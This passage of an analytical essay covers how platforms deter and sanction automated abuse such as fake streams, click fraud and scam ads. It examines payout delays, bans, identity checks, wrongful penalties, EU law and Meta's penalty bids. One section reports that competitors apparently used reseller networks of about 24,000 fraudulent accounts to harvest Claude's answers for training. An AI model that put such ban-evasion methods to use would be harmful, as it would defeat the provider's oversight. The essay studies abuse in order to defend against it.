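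Ad networks have used several of these ideas, though not always in ways that fit the theory. In Edelman's 2008 survey of payment terms, Amazon's affiliate programme paid about 60 days after the end of the month and AdSense about 30. Regnow, a software sales network, held a newcomer's first payment until at least 60 days after the first sale. LinkShare paid weekly but required a legal name and tax number from affiliates in a programme with stricter checks. CPA Empire offered weekly payment to affiliates earning more than $1,000 a week, and Clickbooth to those earning more than $5,000. Rewarding volume looks like a mistake, because bots can produce it. Edelman suggested paying trusted affiliates sooner, and a long record of genuine customers is better evidence of trustworthiness than one good week.

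A platform could also let newcomers choose between a deposit and a payout delay. A musician with little cash could accept delayed royalties, while a company that needed prompt payment could pay the deposit. Neither option would suit an operator who planned to abandon the account within a month or two.

### What a contract can take

A platform that holds the money still needs a legal right to keep it. Courts generally allow a contract to fix in advance what someone will owe for breaking it, but they may refuse to enforce a sum that punishes the person instead of estimating the other side's loss. In California, the party who objects to such a clause in a business contract normally has to show that it was unreasonable when the two sides agreed to it.

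This conflicts with the economics of deterrence. Under Polinsky and Shavell's rule, a service that catches one fake play in four should charge two cents for a play that cost other musicians half a cent. A judge may see that as a penalty of four times the loss. The service could answer that its loss also includes the fraud it misses and the cost of looking for it, but it would need evidence of both. Apple's surcharge of 10% to 50% is probably easier to defend than a €10 charge for a track that earned 99 cents. However, both are charged to labels or distributors, and courts are usually less willing to release a business from its own contract than to release a consumer.

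In a case that began in 2014, former AdSense publishers whose accounts Google had closed challenged its withholding of their earnings. They alleged that Google had a uniform practice of keeping 100% of the unpaid balance, including money that did not come from suspicious activity, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Settles Lawsuit Alleging it Unfairly Kept AdSense Earnings*. The publishers argued that the contract clause was an unlawful penalty and that Google had broken its duty to deal with them in good faith. The judge dismissed the penalty claim, then reconsidered and let the publishers plead it again. She later allowed them to proceed as a class only on the good-faith claim.

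Google denied wrongdoing. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Free Range Content, Inc. v. Google Inc* (2019), which approved the settlement, Google argued that it had a contractual right to at least some of the money. It also argued that publishers had not met their obligations merely by running a website that attracted clicks. The second argument has some force, since advertisers pay to reach potential customers, not bots.

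The settlement covered 200,541 publishers in the US and Canada, from whom Google had withheld $133 million. Google paid $11 million, about 8% of that. Only 9,649 publishers made valid claims, and after legal fees and other costs they shared about $8 million, or 40% of what they had lost. Those with the strongest legal claims received about 60% of their losses, and those with the weakest about 18%.

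Because the case settled, no court decided whether Google's practice was lawful. But the publishers got far enough that keeping a publisher's whole balance looks risky for a platform, particularly if it can identify only part of the balance as fake. A similar dispute may arise over app stores. The US law firm Glancy Prongay Wolke & Rotter is advertising for developers whose Google Play earnings Google withheld, although the advertisement isn't evidence that those developers have a good case.

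A payout delay is probably the legally safest of these designs, because paying on an agreed later date takes nothing from an honest partner. The legal risk comes when the platform catches a partner committing abuse and decides how much of the balance to keep. AdSense's current terms, which let Google pay out the valid part of a closed account's balance, are easier to defend than terms that let a platform keep everything.

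They are also a weaker deterrent. With the two-month delay in the earlier example, the throwaway account earns $60, of which the platform pays $15 before it closes the account and holds the other $45. If the platform can show that only 60% of the held money was fake, it has to pay the remaining $18. The operator then expects $33 in total, which makes another $20 account worth buying. To keep the expected payout below $20, the platform would have to show that about 89% of the held money was fake.

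## Whether banned abusers can be kept out

A platform can ban someone without collecting any money, but the ban achieves little if the person can return under another name. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models a community where new names are free. In each round, members meet in random pairs, and each member cooperates or cheats. Two cooperators get 1 point each. A cheater who meets a cooperator gets 2 points and the cooperator loses 1, while two cheaters get nothing. Everyone can look up a name's history. After each round, some members leave and newcomers replace them.

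When nobody can change names, members can easily sustain cooperation by cooperating with everyone except those who broke the rules in the previous round. A cheater then gains a point now but loses more later. But if new names are free, a member can cheat, drop the old name and return in the next round as a trusted newcomer.

The usual remedy is to distrust newcomers. Friedman and Resnick call this "paying dues": newcomers have to cooperate in their first round, while established members may cheat them. Anyone who replaces a bad name with a new one must go through this again, but so must honest newcomers. If a tenth of the members leave each round, the community loses about 5% of what full cooperation would produce, and if a quarter leave, it loses about 14%. Friedman and Resnick prove that no other stable arrangement does much better in a large community where people sometimes make mistakes.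 Trusting newcomers unless somebody misbehaved in the previous round would help little, because in a large community somebody nearly always has.

Payout delays and deposits are dues of this sort. Unlike the community in the model, a platform can judge who misbehaved and return everyone else's deposit, so its honest newcomers may lose less.

A plain entry fee works badly when some members are much richer than others. Suppose a dollar is worth 1 point to a poor member and 0.01 points to a rich one, as in Friedman and Resnick's example, and a tenth of the members leave each round. A rich member gains an extra point, worth $100, by cheating and has a 90% chance of staying long enough to need another name, so the fee has to exceed about $111 to deter that member. A poor member gains only about 10 points, or $10, from an entire career in the community, and would not join. Music services would have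 the same problem if they set a fee high enough to deter an operator who makes $99,216 a month.

### What a new identity costs

Most platforms require a code sent by text message to open an account. Vendors with thousands of SIM cards receive these codes for paying customers. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), published in *Science*, introduced an index that tracks the daily price of this service in 197 countries and on more than 500 platforms. The table uses average prices for the year to July 2025 from the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*.

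| Country of phone number | Average price | Monthly earnings below which a ban deters | Returning sign-ups the platform must refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | $2.47 | 92% |
| Australia | $3.24 | $1.62 | 95% |
| United States | $0.26 | $0.13 | 99.6% |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | $0.05 | 99.8% |
| Russia | $0.08 | $0.04 | 99.9% |

The third column puts each price into the break-even condition for bans, k > g/h. It assumes that the platform catches half of the abusive accounts each month, that a phone number is all an operator needs, and that the operator has no honest business to lose. The last column takes the throwaway account that earns $30 a month, which is worth $60 to its owner. If the platform recognises and refuses a share s of the operator's attempts to sign up again, the operator has to buy 1/(1 − s) numbers on average for each account that gets through. The ban then deters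 when

k/(1 − s) > g/h

If a phone number costs 26 cents, the platform would have to refuse 99.6% of attempts. It would have to refuse fewer if everyone used Japanese numbers, but an operator can normally choose the country. When a new Russian law banned registering accounts for other people, vendors stopped selling Russian numbers but kept selling numbers from other countries.

Prices also differ by platform, with global averages of 8 cents for Meta and Shopify, 10 cents for Instagram and X, 12 cents for Amazon, 89 cents for Telegram and $1.02 for WhatsApp. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify US Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large vendor and more than 90% with another, largely because platforms now refuse virtual phone numbers. If a failed attempt costs the full 26 cents, a 21% success rate raises the price of a working account to $1.24, which is still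 far below $60.

At these prices, a ban makes abuse unprofitable only where each account earns very little. An earlier study that the university cites found that 200 fake comments sold for about €10, or roughly five cents each. An Instagram account that costs 10 cents must therefore post two comments to cover its price, so Instagram could make the business unprofitable by banning each account after its first comment. Smith's listener accounts earned far more. A bot that played 636 songs a day at half a cent each brought in $3.18 a day, enough to cover the price of a US phone number in about two hours, not counting the subscription.

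But the index covers only the text-message check. A listener account may need little more than that, while the account that collects the royalties needs somewhere to receive them and often a legal name. Banning the account that gets paid should therefore deter abuse much more than banning the bots.

### The Instagram experiments

A platform can also undo the abuse quietly and leave the account open, so that the abuser sees no reason to replace it. DeKoven, Pottinger and colleagues tested this on Instagram in 2017 (*Following Their Footsteps*, 2018). They studied five services that sold popularity to customers who gave them their passwords. The services used these accounts to follow strangers, some of whom followed back, or to trade likes and follows among customers. Three of the services alone took in an estimated $1 million or more a month.

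The researchers set daily limits on likes and follows from the networks that the services used, and acted only on the excess, because Instagram did not want to close accounts that customers also used normally. They divided the accounts into ten equal groups. For six weeks, Instagram blocked the excess immediately in one group, removed excess follows after a day in another, and left a third alone for comparison.

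The services noticed the blocked follows immediately. They cut their activity to just below the limit and kept testing for changes in it, apparently automatically. They did not react to the delayed removal of follows, even though it eliminated the same excess. Hublaagram, which sold mostly likes, took three weeks to adapt when Instagram blocked them.

The services might have missed the delayed removal because it affected so few of their customers. The researchers therefore extended the trial to 90% of the accounts, with a week of delayed removal followed by a week of blocking. The services again reacted only to the blocking.

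Instagram continued both measures for some months, blocking likes and deleting follows a day after they were made. All the services eventually escaped the blocking by moving their likes to other networks, and one built up a large collection of proxy connections to do it. The two services in the same franchise later moved their follows back to the network where Instagram was deleting them, so they had probably never worked out what Instagram was doing.

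DeKoven and colleagues conclude that delayed removal is the better long-term strategy. It clearly protected the detection method better, but it did not deter anyone. The services kept selling follows that vanished the next day, and their customers kept paying. Only Hublaagram gave up, listing everything as "out of stock" when it found it could no longer deliver, and it was responding to sanctions it could see. A hidden sanction can make abuse useless without discouraging it, because a penalty can't deter people who don't know about it. The trial compared the two measures only for follows, since Instagram could not delay the removal of likes.

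A platform that pays for plays or clicks cannot hide a sanction forever, because the operator will notice how much money arrives, but it can delay that information. An operator who sees blocked plays immediately can try a new disguise every day and get about 60 results in two months. If the only feedback is a payment two months later, the operator gets no results in that time. A payout delay therefore slows the operator's learning as well as securing the money. Apple's daily reports of flagged plays undermine this delay if distributors forward them to clients. A distributor could instead use the reports to decide whom to investigate and tell the client only when it withholds payment.

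### Replacing accounts by the thousand

A 2026 case shows that closing individual accounts may achieve little against a well-funded opponent. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, accused three Chinese competitors of secretly collecting its models' answers to train their own. This differs from automated abuse because nobody was faking activity to earn a payment, but Anthropic's main sanction was also to close accounts. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the three companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. They gained access through resellers that ran large networks of these accounts. "When one account is banned, a new one takes its place," Anthropic wrote, and one reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at the same time.

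The resellers spread the cost of replacing banned accounts over many customers. A customer who buys access from a network of 20,000 accounts hardly notices when Anthropic closes a hundred of them.

Anthropic's later accusations against another Chinese company, Alibaba, suggest that closing accounts did not solve the problem. Kanchwala reports in *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba Of Large-Scale AI Theft* that the alleged campaign involved nearly 25,000 fake accounts and 28.8 million exchanges. In September, 93.5 The Lloyd reported that Anthropic had attributed a further 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July, from more than 3,500 accounts. If those accounts produced all the traffic, they averaged up to 43,000 exchanges each, compared with fewer than 700 in the campaigns Anthropic described in February. An abuser who gets that much use from each account can afford to pay a lot for the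 next one. All these figures are based on Anthropic's own claims about its competitors.

### Making it expensive to return

One person can use hundreds of phone numbers but has only one or two passports. Google Play has verified developers' identities since 2023, and Google is extending the requirement to apps that Android users install from elsewhere. Developers must give their legal name, address, email and phone number, and may have to upload an official ID, according to PocketGamer.biz's *Google to require identity verification for all Android app developers*. One stated aim is to stop banned developers from returning under new names. Google (2026) set 30 September as the start date for the wider requirement in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand, and other countries are due to follow from 2027.

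Google's evidence for requiring identity verification is weak. Storyboard18's *Google to require identity verification for all Android app developers starting 2026* cites Google's finding that malware is more than 50 times as common in apps from outside Google Play. But Google Play also checks apps before publishing them, so identity verification may explain only a small part of the difference. The staggered rollout should provide better evidence. If fewer banned developers reappear in the first four countries than in similar countries still waiting for the requirement, verification is the most likely reason.

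Platforms can also ask companies for proof of registration. Since 2023, Google has required new organisations on Play to provide a D-U-N-S number, a standard business identifier, and it extended this to older accounts in 2025. According to Zonal's *Google Play • Developer Verification* (2026), Apple has asked organisations for one since the App Store began. Apple still terminated 193,000 developer accounts in 2025, though many may have belonged to individuals, who don't need the number. An operator can also register another company. If that costs $100, it would deter someone whose account is worth $60, but it would be a minor expense for someone making thousands.

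Checks on payout accounts are harder to avoid, since the money has to reach the operator somehow. A platform can require the name on the bank account to match the verified identity, and refuse any bank account that a banned client has used. Payment details also seem hard to keep separate. Anthropic says that shared payment methods helped connect DeepSeek's accounts, although their owner was apparently trying to avoid detection. Those accounts were paying Anthropic rather than collecting from it, but an operator who collects royalties under fifty names also has to keep payment details separate.

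Banning linked accounts works best when the link between them is something expensive to replace. Google (2025) introduced device recall, a feature then in testing that lets an app's developer store a little information about a phone and read it again after the owner resets the phone. The developer can then refuse a banned user who comes back on the same phone with a new number. If another phone costs $60, the ban deters the owner of the $30-a-month account without any other check. Smith ran his bots on rented cloud computers, and buying a phone for each group of accounts would have cost him much more. But people sell their phones, so an honest buyer could be refused because the previous owner was banned.

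Even links that the platform fails to find can make returning more expensive, because the operator has to pay to hide them. One of the Instagram services had to arrange a network of proxies. Separate phones, bank accounts and internet connections also add to k.

Shared lists of offenders extend a ban beyond the company that imposed it, with much the same effect as banning linked accounts together. If an operator earns $30 a month under one identity on each of five music services, and each service has a 10% monthly chance of detecting the fraud, sharing cuts the operator's expected earnings from $1,500 to about $366. The Streaming Integrity Initiative has promised to share information, which could have a similar effect among distributors. Anthropic also shares technical signs of abuse with other AI companies and cloud providers. Neither has published evidence that sharing kept offenders out.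 A shared list also spreads mistakes, so a musician wrongly banned by one service would lose access to all five.

### Privacy, exclusion and borrowed names

Some people have good reasons not to give their names. Friedman and Resnick mention online support groups for people with AIDS, which could not function if members had to identify themselves. According to FeedBagel's *Google's Android Developer Verification Policy Raises Privacy and Open-Source Concerns*, critics of Google's policy object that it creates a central database of developers' identities that governments could access. A developer of an app for political dissidents would have more to fear from such a database than a games company.

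Friedman and Resnick proposed a way to give people permanent pseudonyms without revealing their identities. Each person could get only one certificate for each community. Friedman and Resnick compare the process to signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside. An intermediary checks who sent the envelope and that the person has not asked before, then signs the outside. The carbon paper copies the signature onto the letter, which contains the person's chosen pseudonym. The intermediary knows that the person has a certificate but not which pseudonym is on it. If the community bans that pseudonym, the person cannot get another. Encryption can serve the same purpose as the envelope. The method would suit a review site better than a music service, which usually has to know whom it is paying.

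Another compromise is to ask for identification only from people whose activity is large enough to matter. *Governments Should Mandate Tiered Anonymity on Social-Media Platforms to Counter Deepfakes* (Khachaturov, Schnyder and Mullins, 2025) suggests letting small social media accounts stay pseudonymous while larger ones privately link theirs to a legal identity. A similar threshold for payments would encourage operators to split their earnings across accounts. If a music service paid out up to $10 without identification, an operator with 26-cent accounts could collect nearly $10 from each. The service could avoid this by letting anyone upload music anonymously but asking for identification before the first payment, however small. Hobbyists who never withdraw money would never have to identify themselves. Asking for identification at payment wouldn't affect listener accounts or fake reviewers,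 since the platform doesn't pay them.

Identity checks can also exclude innocent people. Tech Times' *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) reports complaints from Russian passport holders, including a paying subscriber in New Zealand, that Anthropic suspended their accounts after checking their identity. Anthropic has not confirmed that nationality was the reason. Google plans a separate type of developer account for students and hobbyists, with limited distribution, according to Help Net Security's *Google cleans house, bans 80,000 developer accounts from the Play Store*. That seems a sensible compromise, because an account that can reach only a few people is of little use to an abuser.

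The most serious practical objection to removal is that operators can return under other people's names. A market in accounts already exists where people have trouble getting their own. *Код вне доступа* (Белый, 2026), an article in the Russian newspaper *Izvestia*, describes fraudsters selling fake Claude accounts at inflated prices to Russians, who may find that the accounts don't work. Such unreliable sellers also make returning more expensive for banned operators. Operators can also steal accounts from honest users. Experts interviewed for Ofcom's *Fraudulent advertising and account integrity* said that verification checks and multi-factor authentication can greatly reduce unauthorised access, though they cause legitimate users some inconvenience.

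Renting an identity is harder to prevent than stealing one because the owner cooperates. Someone who never intends to publish an app or release a song loses nothing when a platform bans their name, and might rent it out for $100. An identity check then raises k to only about $100, no matter how secure the passport is. That would deter an operator whose account is worth $60, but not one whose account earns $1,000 a month with a 50% monthly chance of detection, because that account is worth $2,000. To make a $100 name unprofitable at that rate of detection, the platform would have to limit new accounts to earning less than $50 a month until they had built up an honest record.

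A platform could also make lending a name riskier by billing the lender for any clawback or penalty. Unlike the operator, the lender has given a real address and may have money to lose. Some lenders, however, will not have understood what they agreed to.

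## How often innocent people are punished

When abuse is rare, many of the accounts that even a good detector catches can belong to innocent people. Most of the calculations so far assume that every account caught belongs to an operator. Suppose 1% of a music service's 100,000 accounts are abusive, and its detector flags 95% of the abusive accounts and 1% of the honest ones. It catches 950 of the 1,000 operators and 990 of the 99,000 honest musicians, so about 51% of the people it flags are innocent.

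Suppose each abusive account would take another $60 from honest musicians if the service left it open, and each honest account would earn its owner another $2,000. Banning all 1,940 flagged accounts would save honest musicians $57,000 but cost innocent musicians $1.98 million. Fining each account $10 would cost innocent musicians $9,900 and collect up to $9,500 from the operators of abusive accounts, before counting any deterrence.

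More generally, let q be the probability that a flagged account is abusive, B the benefit of sanctioning it if it is, and H the harm of sanctioning it if it isn't. The sanction does more good than harm when

q > H/(B + H)

For the ban, B is $60 and H is $2,000, so the service should be at least 97% sure before banning an account. For the fine, both are $10 if the operator pays, so 50% is enough. The detector's 49% is just below that, and a little deterrence would make up the difference. To justify bans on a single flag, the detector would have to flag no more than about one honest account in 3,500.

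When deterrence works, a larger share of the people flagged are innocent. If sanctions reduced abuse to 0.1% of accounts and the detector stayed the same, it would flag 95 operators and 999 honest musicians, so 91% of the people flagged would be innocent.

### Fake plays that the musician didn't buy

A service can also correctly identify fake plays but blame the wrong person. *Streaming Manipulation Guidance for Members* (2026), published by IMPALA, a European association of independent music companies, distinguishes fraudsters from musicians who bought promotion without realising that it relied on bots, and from those whose music somebody else used without their knowledge. Withholding royalties for fake plays is fair to all three groups because nobody listened, but a fine or a takedown implies that the musician did something wrong.

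Spotify has issued €10 fines over the unwanted bot-driven playlists that EmuBands describes, and EmuBands passes these fines on to the artists. RouteNote says such playlists are increasingly common and can lead Spotify to remove the release. Neither distributor says how often innocent artists are punished.

Bot operators have reasons to play songs by artists who never hired them. According to The FADER's *How music distributors, bots, and streaming platforms are stopping legitimate artists* (2024), some promotion companies do it as a free sample, hoping the artist will notice the extra plays and buy more. IMPALA adds that operators mix genuine songs with their own to make the bots look like ordinary listeners.

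Some distributors seem to overlook the possibility that someone else bought an artist's fake plays. Random Sounds says that the fines apply only where there is evidence of fake plays, so people who don't buy plays "are not unfairly impacted", but that evidence doesn't show who bought them. TuneCore similarly tells customers who say they never paid for plays that Spotify found a high number of fake ones, which also leaves open who bought them.

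Spotify's 90% threshold gives the least protection to musicians with few listeners, since a song with 50 real plays reaches it after about 450 fake ones. According to The FADER, Spotify has called cases of artists caught up against their will a "small minority of total artificial streaming activity". That could be true even if most of the people it penalises are innocent. If one operator buys 9.9 million fake plays and 100 musicians each receive 1,000 unwanted ones, the musicians account for 1% of the fake plays but 100 of the 101 people involved.

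The penalty can be much larger than €10. In May 2024 DistroKid froze tens of thousands in royalties owed to Devi McCallion, a musician with an established following. She spent a month corresponding mostly with chatbots, and learned only after she complained publicly that DistroKid was investigating her for streaming fraud. She denied it, and DistroKid released the money hours after The FADER asked for comment. A few months earlier, TuneCore had taken down music by Benn Jordan, who records as The Flashbulb, over "abnormal streaming activity" on at least one release. It restored the music within days and said an internal error had caused it to remove the music before notifying him. Neither company seems to have shown that the musician bought plays.

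### App developers and advertisers

Apple publishes the most useful figures on mistakes, though they are hard to interpret. In 2025, it terminated 193,035 developer accounts, received 10,127 appeals and restored 499 accounts, which is about 5% of appeals and 0.26% of terminations. If developers who did not appeal were wrongly terminated as often as those who did, there would be about 9,500 mistakes. The true number is probably lower, since innocent people have more reason to appeal, unless Apple also rejects many good appeals. Apple says most appeals fail because most of the terminations were for fraud, but this assumes that its fraud findings were correct, which appeals are supposed to check.

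Developers in the EU have a separate complaints process. Apple's *App Store annual report on P2B internal complaint-handling system* lists 211 complaints over the five years to July 2025, of which 22 led Apple to reverse its decision. Of the five reversals in the most recent year, two followed investigations that found evidence in the developer's favour and three came after developers addressed a violation, so not every reversal was an admission of error.

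Zac Wood, who makes an app called Attics, submitted a minor update after nearly two years, then learned that Apple was permanently terminating his account for "a pattern of manipulative or misleading behavior". Wood, quoted in the blog post *Developer Accounts Nearly Terminated*, says Apple gave no evidence or specific reasons. Apple rejected his appeal and said it would close any further appeals without review. The post's title suggests that Apple eventually relented.

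In November 2025 Google acknowledged that it sometimes suspends legitimate advertisers because "we didn't get it right". It reported an 80% cut in wrongful suspensions but gave no totals. If even 1% of that year's 24.9 million suspensions were wrong, 249,000 were mistakes. For publishers, who are more likely to be accused of click fraud, even a percentage is hard to find. The lawsuit over withheld AdSense earnings doesn't provide one because it concerned how much money Google could keep.

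Appeals on social media succeed far more often than appeals to Apple. *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (European Commission, 2026) reports that platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions users appealed. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that hears disputes with social media companies, found against the platform in 35% of the account suspensions it was able to review, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). Most of these cases have nothing to do with bots, and fraud may be easier to judge than hate speech, for example. But the Appeals Centre also disagreed with 19 of the 33 fraud and scam removals it reviewed. That sample is tiny, but it is a reason to be careful about assuming that fraud accusations are usually right.

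### Sabotage

If a platform punishes whoever receives fake plays or clicks, someone can get a competitor punished by buying some for them. An ordinary bot operator loses money when the platform detects the bots, but a saboteur wants them detected, so simple bots are enough. Better detection can therefore make sabotage easier, unless the platform also gets better at working out who paid for the fake activity.

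Harsher sanctions also give rivals more reason to sabotage a competitor. Suppose the bots cost $20 and a competitor's ban is worth $500 to the rival. Sabotage then pays if the chance of causing a ban is above 4%. A €10 fine on the competitor would be worth almost nothing to the rival.

Extortionists have tried to use the same threat. KrebsOnSecurity (2020) describes an email whose sender demanded $5,000 in bitcoin from a website owner and threatened to flood the site's AdSense ads with bot traffic. The sender predicted that Google would limit the ads for about a month, and that a second attack could lead to a permanent ban. A publisher earning $1,000 a month would lose less from a one-month interruption than from paying $5,000. A permanent ban would cost that publisher $36,000 over three years, so paying might look reasonable to someone who trusted the extortionist and put the chance of a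 ban above 14%.

The website owner thought the threat was probably empty, although AdSense had detected substantially more invalid traffic on his site in the previous month. Google told KrebsOnSecurity that sabotage was "extremely rare in practice" and that its systems looked for it. Google has more data than anyone else, but successful sabotage looks like ordinary fraud, so Google can count only the cases it recognises.

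There is better evidence that third parties buy fake plays for other people's songs. In late June 2026, daily plays of Malcolm Todd's "Earrings" rose nearly 70%, moving it from fourth to first on Spotify's US chart. The Next Web's *Spotify pushes back on Kalshi and Polymarket* (2026) reports that the jump coincided with a bet on the prediction market Kalshi over which song would be most streamed in June. Spotify concluded that bots generated many of the plays and removed about 500,000. Nobody has suggested that Todd was involved.

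The buyer apparently wanted the song to succeed, not to sabotage it, but the case still shows that fake plays are poor evidence against the artist. If the plays Spotify removed explain the whole jump, "Earrings" had about 700,000 real plays a day, and its share of fake plays was far below the 90% threshold. The same half a million fake plays on an unknown musician's song would have triggered the fine.

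Automation also makes false accusations easier to make. In October 2026, Media Nov Records used an automated tool to claim ownership of musician Samantha Shokin's recording of a 19th-century Bulgarian folk song. YouTube took down the video, put a strike on her channel and rejected both her appeals. According to Novaknown's *YouTube Pulled a Musician's Song on an AI Content Mill's Automated Claim* (2026), the company had ignored Shokin's messages but dropped the claim within minutes of an email from the news site 404 Media. The case involved copyright, as the DistroKid takedowns did, but a rival could use the same kind of claim to get a competitor's work removed.

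### Small fines and severe bans

A service can refund a wrongful €10 fine without lasting harm, which is a fair argument for fines, but few people will ask for the refund. If an appeal takes an hour, a musician who values that hour at €15 would lose by appealing, even if success were certain. A service that wrongly fined 990 people might receive only a handful of appeals and conclude that its detector was accurate.

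A small fine can also lead to a much larger sanction. Random Sounds takes down a fined track automatically, and it says Spotify marks the artist's and label's names as previously involved in fake streaming. Spotify may then block them permanently, whichever distributor they use. A musician who pays the €10 to avoid an argument may not know about these consequences. The fine's main advantage is that the service can easily reverse it, but this is lost if the takedown and the mark on the artist's name remain.

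Defenders of bans usually argue that platforms demand more proof before imposing them. Google Play normally waits for several strikes, and Meta reportedly bans advertisers only when it is at least 95% sure of fraud. In the opening example, 95% would be slightly below the required 97% but far better than 49%. However, Google and Apple can skip their usual steps in cases of fraud, which is where an innocent person would most need them. DistroKid has a three-strike system for streaming fraud, but McCallion says she had no strikes before it froze her money.

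People also have more reason to challenge a ban than a fine, so mistaken bans should come to light more often. But only about one in 20 terminated Apple developers appealed. Most of the others were probably guilty, but some may have given up. Krystle Delgado, a music lawyer, told The FADER that hiring a lawyer is a good way to get a distributor to respond, but can cost more than the royalties at stake. McCallion and Shokin both got results after a journalist intervened, and Jordan's fans flooded TuneCore with complaints, but someone with 50 listeners has no such option.

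### What EU law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act gives people some protection against wrongful sanctions. Article 23, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires online platforms to suspend users who frequently post "manifestly illegal content", but only after a warning and for a reasonable period. The platform must judge each case separately, considering the number of illegal items, their share of the user's posts, how serious they were and, where possible, what the user intended. Considering intent would help a musician whose songs someone else had put on a bot-driven playlist.

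But Article 23 probably doesn't cover most fake plays. Under the act's text, published by the Council of the European Union, content is manifestly illegal only if a layperson could see that it is illegal without any real analysis, and a song played by bots is normally legal content. The act lets platforms take other measures against people who break their terms, so a platform may be able to close an account over fake clicks without first giving the warning that Article 23 requires.

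Other parts of the act still apply to platforms that enforce their own terms. Platforms must act proportionately and give reasons when they remove content, close an account or restrict payments over what a user has posted. The reasons must include the facts the platform relied on and how to challenge the decision. Users have at least six months to complain, and a person must be involved in reviewing automated decisions. A platform need not give reasons for "deceptive high-volume commercial content", which might describe Smith's catalogue, but the platform itself decides what fits that description. It is also unclear how these duties apply when Spotify charges a distributor and the distributor deducts the fine from a musician's balance. IMPALA says that labels disputing a penalty can be sent back and forth between the two companies.

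The act also requires companies to report the possible error rate of their automated moderation, but that number could easily mislead readers. The service in the opening example could truthfully report that it wrongly flags only 1% of honest accounts, even though 51% of the people it flags are innocent.

The Stanford Center for Internet and Society explains that users can take disputes, including those over demonetisation, to an outside body. In practice, this has done little for people who lose their accounts. Appeals Centre Europe received more than 14,000 requests about suspensions, of which more than 5,000 fell within its remit. It reviewed fewer than 150, mainly because the platforms did not supply the content. It decides the other cases in the user's favour by default, but its decisions are not binding. It covers only six social media platforms and excludes copyright, so it could not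 hear a dispute over a Spotify fine or a claim like the one against Shokin.

### Safeguards

A warning before the first fine would give musicians a chance to report a suspicious playlist. EmuBands says that artists who report these playlists promptly are more likely to avoid a fine or win an appeal. But if every track got a warning, an operator with 100,000 tracks could keep replacing them and never pay. The service should instead give one warning to each person whose identity the service or the distributor has checked.

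Waiting for a second flag before imposing a severe sanction can also protect many innocent people. In the opening example, it would spare about 980 of the 990 honest musicians and still catch about 903 of the 950 operators, provided the same bots didn't trigger both flags. A service could help ensure this by not counting further plays from a playlist the musician has already reported.

Explaining a penalty helps honest musicians defend themselves, but it can also help operators improve their bots. A reasonable compromise would be for the service to name the track, the month and the playlist or country the fake plays came from, without revealing how it recognised them. Operators would still learn something, but less than from a full explanation.

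For small fines, automatic refunds would probably do more good than a better appeals process. Once a service decides that a playlist runs on bots, it can check every song on the playlist and refund musicians who have no apparent connection to the playlist's owner. Some operators would get refunds too, but at €10 a track that mistake is fairly cheap if the service limits refunds per person.

Refunds can't give a banned musician back their listeners. A service could leave the music up while it considers an appeal and hold only the payments, so that an operator would earn nothing and an honest musician would keep their audience. McCallion's case shows that the hold would need a deadline.

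## Whether the platform gains from the abuse it fines

Doubt about who is guilty is a good reason to prefer a small charge to a ban, but a platform that earns money from the suspects also has a financial reason to prefer it. The best-documented example is Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, which charges advertisers more when it suspects them of fraud. Most of the evidence comes from internal documents that Reuters reporters Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham described in late 2025, in articles that The Pulitzer Prizes has republished. Meta says the documents present "a selective view" of its work against scams.

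Scammers pay platforms to run ads, such as fake investment offers, whereas operators who fake clicks take money out of an ad network. In late 2024 Meta estimated that it earned about $7 billion a year from ads with clear signs of fraud. It projected that a broader category, including ads for illegal gambling and banned products, would bring in about $16 billion, or 10.1% of its 2024 revenue. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, called the second estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" and said the true figure was lower, but declined to give it.

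### Penalty bids

Advertisers compete for space on Facebook and Instagram in an automated auction. Before the bidding, Meta's systems estimate the probability that each advertiser is committing fraud. If the estimate is at least 95%, Meta bans the advertiser. Since 2024, Meta has made likely scammers below that threshold pay more to win an auction, which it calls a penalty bid.

Suppose that in a simplified auction, a suspected scammer bids $15 to show an ad a thousand times, two honest advertisers bid $10 and $9, and the winner pays just enough to beat the next bid. As a penalty, Meta divides the suspect's bid by 1.4 before ranking it. The $15 bid counts as $10.71, which still wins, but the suspect has to pay $14 to beat the $10 bid. If Meta divides by 1.6 instead, the bid counts as about $9.38 and loses.

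| Treatment of the suspect | Winner | Meta receives |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Suspect | $10.00 |
| Bid divided by 1.4 | Suspect | $14.00 |
| Bid divided by 1.6 | Honest advertiser | $9.38 |
| Ban | Honest advertiser | $9.00 |

Meta earns the most under the smaller penalty, which leaves the scam ad running. The larger penalty keeps the ad out, but Meta then earns less than it would with no penalty. Even a suspected scammer who loses the auction raises the honest advertiser's price by 38 cents. Santa Clara County's *Complaint for Violations of the False Advertising Law* (2026), a California lawsuit against Meta, similarly alleges that scam bidders drive up prices for legitimate advertisers and displace their ads.

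Meta's penalties seem to have been large enough to keep some suspects from advertising. Stone said tests in the months after the launch showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue. If most suspects had paid the surcharge, revenue should have risen. KTVU's *Meta scam ad lawsuit alleges company profited billions while misleading users* quotes a complaint's claim that "the riskier the advertiser, the more money Meta makes". The tests suggest this was not true of total revenue, though it may be true of each ad Meta sells.

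However, Stone compared penalty bids with no penalty, while Meta's critics wanted bans, which would probably have cost the company more. Scam reports are also an imperfect measure of scams, because people who get no response may stop reporting. Meta's safety staff estimated in 2023 that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of users' valid reports about fraudsters messaging them.

Penalty bids do avoid the problem of unpaid fines, because the scammer pays the penalty as part of the price of the ad.

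The 95% threshold is harder to defend. Under the earlier rule for deciding when to impose a sanction, it makes sense only if wrongly banning an honest advertiser does 19 times as much harm as banning a real scammer does good. That ratio is plausible for an account that fakes $60 worth of plays, but much less so for one that may take somebody's savings. Meta, however, loses ad sales when it bans an advertiser and doesn't bear the victims' losses when it leaves a scammer active.

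### What Meta was willing to lose

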